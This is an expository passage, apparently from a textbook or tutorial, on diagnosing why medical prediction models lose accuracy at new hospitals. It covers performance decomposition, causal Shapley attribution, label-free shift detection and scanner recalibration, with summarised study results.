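Reweighting by disease stage separates the effect of one known factor from everything else. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a more general method, which splits the change in performance into three parts. The method compares the old and new sites on a shared mix of cases, weighted towards the kinds of case that are common at both. A kind of case with share p at the old site and q at the new one has a weight proportional to pq/(p + q) in the shared mix.

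Here is a made-up example in which the cases differ only in age.

| Age | Share, old hospital | Share, new hospital | Shared mix | Error, old hospital | Error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 10% | 27% | 10% | 10% |
| 40 to 70 | 30% | 30% | 47% | 20% | 25% |
| Over 70 | 10% | 60% | 27% | 30% | 40% |

The average error rises from 15% at the old hospital to 32.5% at the new one. The split goes from one to the other in three moves:

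1. Keep the old hospital's error rates but use the shared mix. The error becomes 20%, so 5 points come from having more of the harder patients that the old hospital also saw.
2. Keep the shared mix but use the new hospital's error rates. The error becomes 25%, so 5 points come from a change in how inputs relate to labels.
3. Use the new hospital's own mix. The error becomes 32.5%, so 7.5 points come from patients who were rare in the old data.

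With many variables, there are too many kinds of case to tabulate. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell the two sites apart and give the most weight to the cases whose site is hardest to predict.

The researchers tried this on a model that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. Trained in West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% in Maryland. The three parts of the drop in accuracy were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 points, with standard errors of 0.66, 0.97 and 0.68, so the second part made up about three quarters of the drop. They had left out education level, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from that state.

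The remedy depends on which part is large. If the first part is large, reweighting the old training data may be enough. If the second is large, the model needs new labels or a variable that was missing, and if the third is large, it needs data on the unfamiliar cases. In another experiment, the training data included nobody over 25, and the third part was 17.21 points.

In an anticausal task such as diagnosis from medical images, a change in prevalence alters the probability of disease given the image. The method would therefore count the change in the second part, which would lead the analyst towards expensive relabelling. The analyst can avoid this by computing the shared mix over diagnoses instead of inputs, which the method allows. The first and third parts then measure the change in prevalence, and the second measures the change in errors among patients with the same diagnosis.

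The third part also affects how to interpret an ordinary external test. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a generative model that scores how closely each outside patient resembles the development data. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity in every comparison, so a difference in performance between hospitals may mostly reflect patients who differ from those in the development data.

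### Splitting a drop by cause

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a drop in performance among the factors of a causal graph, such as the mix of ages or the way scanners produce images. The effect of changing one factor can depend on which others have already changed. Suppose a new scanner alone raises the error by 4 points, a new labelling policy alone by 2, and both together by 10. The scanner adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6. The labelling policy gets the other 4. This average over all orders is the Shapley value, from game theory. To estimate the error under each combination, Zhang and colleagues reweight the old data so that only the chosen factors match the new site.

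They tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained at four hospitals in the US Midwest and used at four in the South. They had deliberately removed older patients from the training data and used only 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 southern patients or on both datasets merged.

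The method's result depends on the causal graph it is given. In a simulation where Zhang and colleagues gave it a graph with the wrong arrow between input and label, it attributed the change in performance to factors that had not changed independently.

The same approach can separate the effects of scanners from those of labelling. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions, using scans of 53 patients from four centres with outlines by seven annotators. When the test outlines came from a different annotator, labelling accounted for 7.4 points of lost overlap between the model's outlines and the annotator's, and image acquisition for 1.6. When the scans came from a different centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5 points and labelling for 2.6.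 The two larger figures had standard deviations of about 9 points, so a single comparison between two hospitals could easily mislead.

### Tracing a miss to its source

Suppose the pneumonia predictor catches 62% of the sick patients on the fixed machine, against a forecast of 80%. The analyst can look for the source in this order:

1. Check the labels. A panel rereads images from both hospitals under one set of instructions, without knowing the hospital or the prediction. If the sensitivity is close to 80% with the panel's labels, the hospitals were labelling differently.
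2. Check the test. If the forecast relied on edited or generated images, compare the predictor's scores on them with its scores on real images from the new scanner, among patients with the same diagnosis and severity. A clear difference means that the test did not represent the real change.
3. Check the graph. Perhaps sicker patients get the portable machine at the new hospital, which leaves milder pneumonia on the fixed one. If the errors match the forecast once the analyst splits patients by severity, the graph lacked an arrow from severity to scanner.
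4. Look for a missing entry. If the shortfall remains, train a classifier to tell the hospitals apart among patients who match on every listed variable, and show a radiographer the images it places most confidently.

Labels come first because every later comparison uses them.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) give a more formal version of the third check in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. For each variable in the graph, they weight the patients so that the variable's causes have the same distribution at both sites, then compare the variable's distribution between the sites. Any remaining difference means that the site affects the variable directly.

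They used this on a predictor of skin conditions, trained on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the true condition was among the predictor's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US and 12.86 in Colombia. The tests showed that the site directly affected everything in the graph: the patients' ages, how common some conditions were among patients of the same age and sex, and the images of patients with the same condition. For example, among older women with one category of harmless growth, cases had a median of three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

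Their other case shows the danger of a fix that assumes the wrong kind of shift. They trained a model to predict long stays in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units and tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates across ages cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. The reason for admission, which was missing from the data, probably influenced every other variable.

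A forecast that a gap between groups will stay the same is therefore safe only if certain arrows from the site are absent. These tests can detect an arrow, but with few patients they can't rule one out. Schrouff and colleagues also couldn't test unrecorded variables.

### Identifying the shift without labels

Diagnoses may take months to arrive, while images and predictions are available at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use them to work out whether the prevalence has changed, the images have changed, or both. Their method works as follows:

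1. Compare the predictor's outputs on new images with its outputs on a reference set from validation. Separately, compare the images' features, using a network trained without any labels.
2. If either comparison shows a difference, estimate the new prevalence from the outputs and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, only the prevalence changed.
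4. If it remains, the images changed. Prevalence changed too if the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer differ after it.

Both the outputs and the features from trained networks need to be compared. With mammograms from 250 examinations, comparing outputs detected only 25% of the scanner changes, while comparing features detected at least 80%. But comparing outputs was more sensitive to changes in prevalence.

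Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by resampling the data to create known shifts. It identified prevalence changes correctly 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified scanner changes correctly 89% of the time on average with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. When both prevalence and scanner changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, but only about 75% to 79% on the PadChest X-rays and the mammograms.

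The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, because both change the images. The analyst therefore still needs records of equipment, age and sex. The method also can't detect a new labelling policy, which leaves the images and predictions unchanged. A detected shift doesn't necessarily mean that patients are worse off. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a pathology model at two outside sites and found that a change in the inputs did not reliably predict a drop in performance.

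### Breast screening after a change of scanner

If only the scanner has changed, the hospital can sometimes correct the predictor without any new diagnoses. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They used images from one maker's scanner in the UK to set the alarm threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested the network on three other makers' scanners. The AUC held up on all three, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced.

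Their correction matches the distribution of scores on the new scanner to the distribution on the old one. For example, if the top 10% of images score above 0.6 on the old scanner and above 0.8 on the new one, the method turns 0.8 into 0.6. This keeps the images in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

The table shows Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| New scanner | Before correction | After correction |
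|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The gain on the IMS Giotto scanner was very large. On the other two scanners, the correction restored the researchers' chosen balance but did not improve the index. About 250 examinations from the new scanner and about 1,000 from the old one were enough.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from the original scanner. Without correction, sensitivity and specificity moved apart immediately. Refitting the correction each week on the previous two weeks' examinations (250 a week) quickly brought the two back together. The researchers did not test a real update.

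The method assumes that the new scanner's patients have cancer about as often as the old one's. This assumption is often reasonable in breast screening but could be dangerous for the pneumonia predictor. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%, that predictor should flag 22.4% of patients at a prevalence of 10% and 35.2% at a prevalence of 30%. Matching the second hospital's scores to the first's would reduce the share of patients flagged there to 22.4%, leaving many sick patients unflagged. If the analyst knows the new prevalence, they can first resample the reference set to match it.

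### What to do about each kind of miss

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| AUC holds within each group, but sensitivity and specificity have moved | Recalibrate, separately for each scanner |
| Sensitivity and specificity match the forecast, but the disease is more or less common | Correct the probabilities for prevalence |
| The hospitals label differently | Relabel a sample under one policy before changing the predictor |
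| AUC is lower among patients who were rare in training | Collect and label such cases, then retrain |
| AUC is lower on one scanner and no correction helps | Restrict use to the other scanners |
| The test images did not resemble the real change | Replace them with real images from the new scanner and redo the forecast |
| A variable outside the list, or a missing arrow, explains the miss | Revise the list and the graph, then repeat the steps that depend on them |

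Correcting for prevalence is the easiest repair. According to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, it needs only an estimate of the new prevalence and works on a purchased predictor whose internals the hospital can't see. Recalibration can't repair a fall in AUC, because it doesn't change how the predictor ranks patients.

The hospital can make the whole comparison in a silent trial, where the predictor runs on current patients but doctors don't act on its output. *The silent trial* describes a trial in which the performance of a model that detects kidney obstruction dropped sharply. The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average instead of 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney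 raised its AUC only slightly and left the other measures unchanged. The team had to try this repair to learn that the first two causes were not enough to explain the drop.

Once a hospital's results have led to a change in the list of invariances or the predictor, that hospital can no longer provide an independent test. Data from its later patients can show whether the change worked there, but a forecast of the predictor's performance at other hospitals needs to be checked at another hospital.
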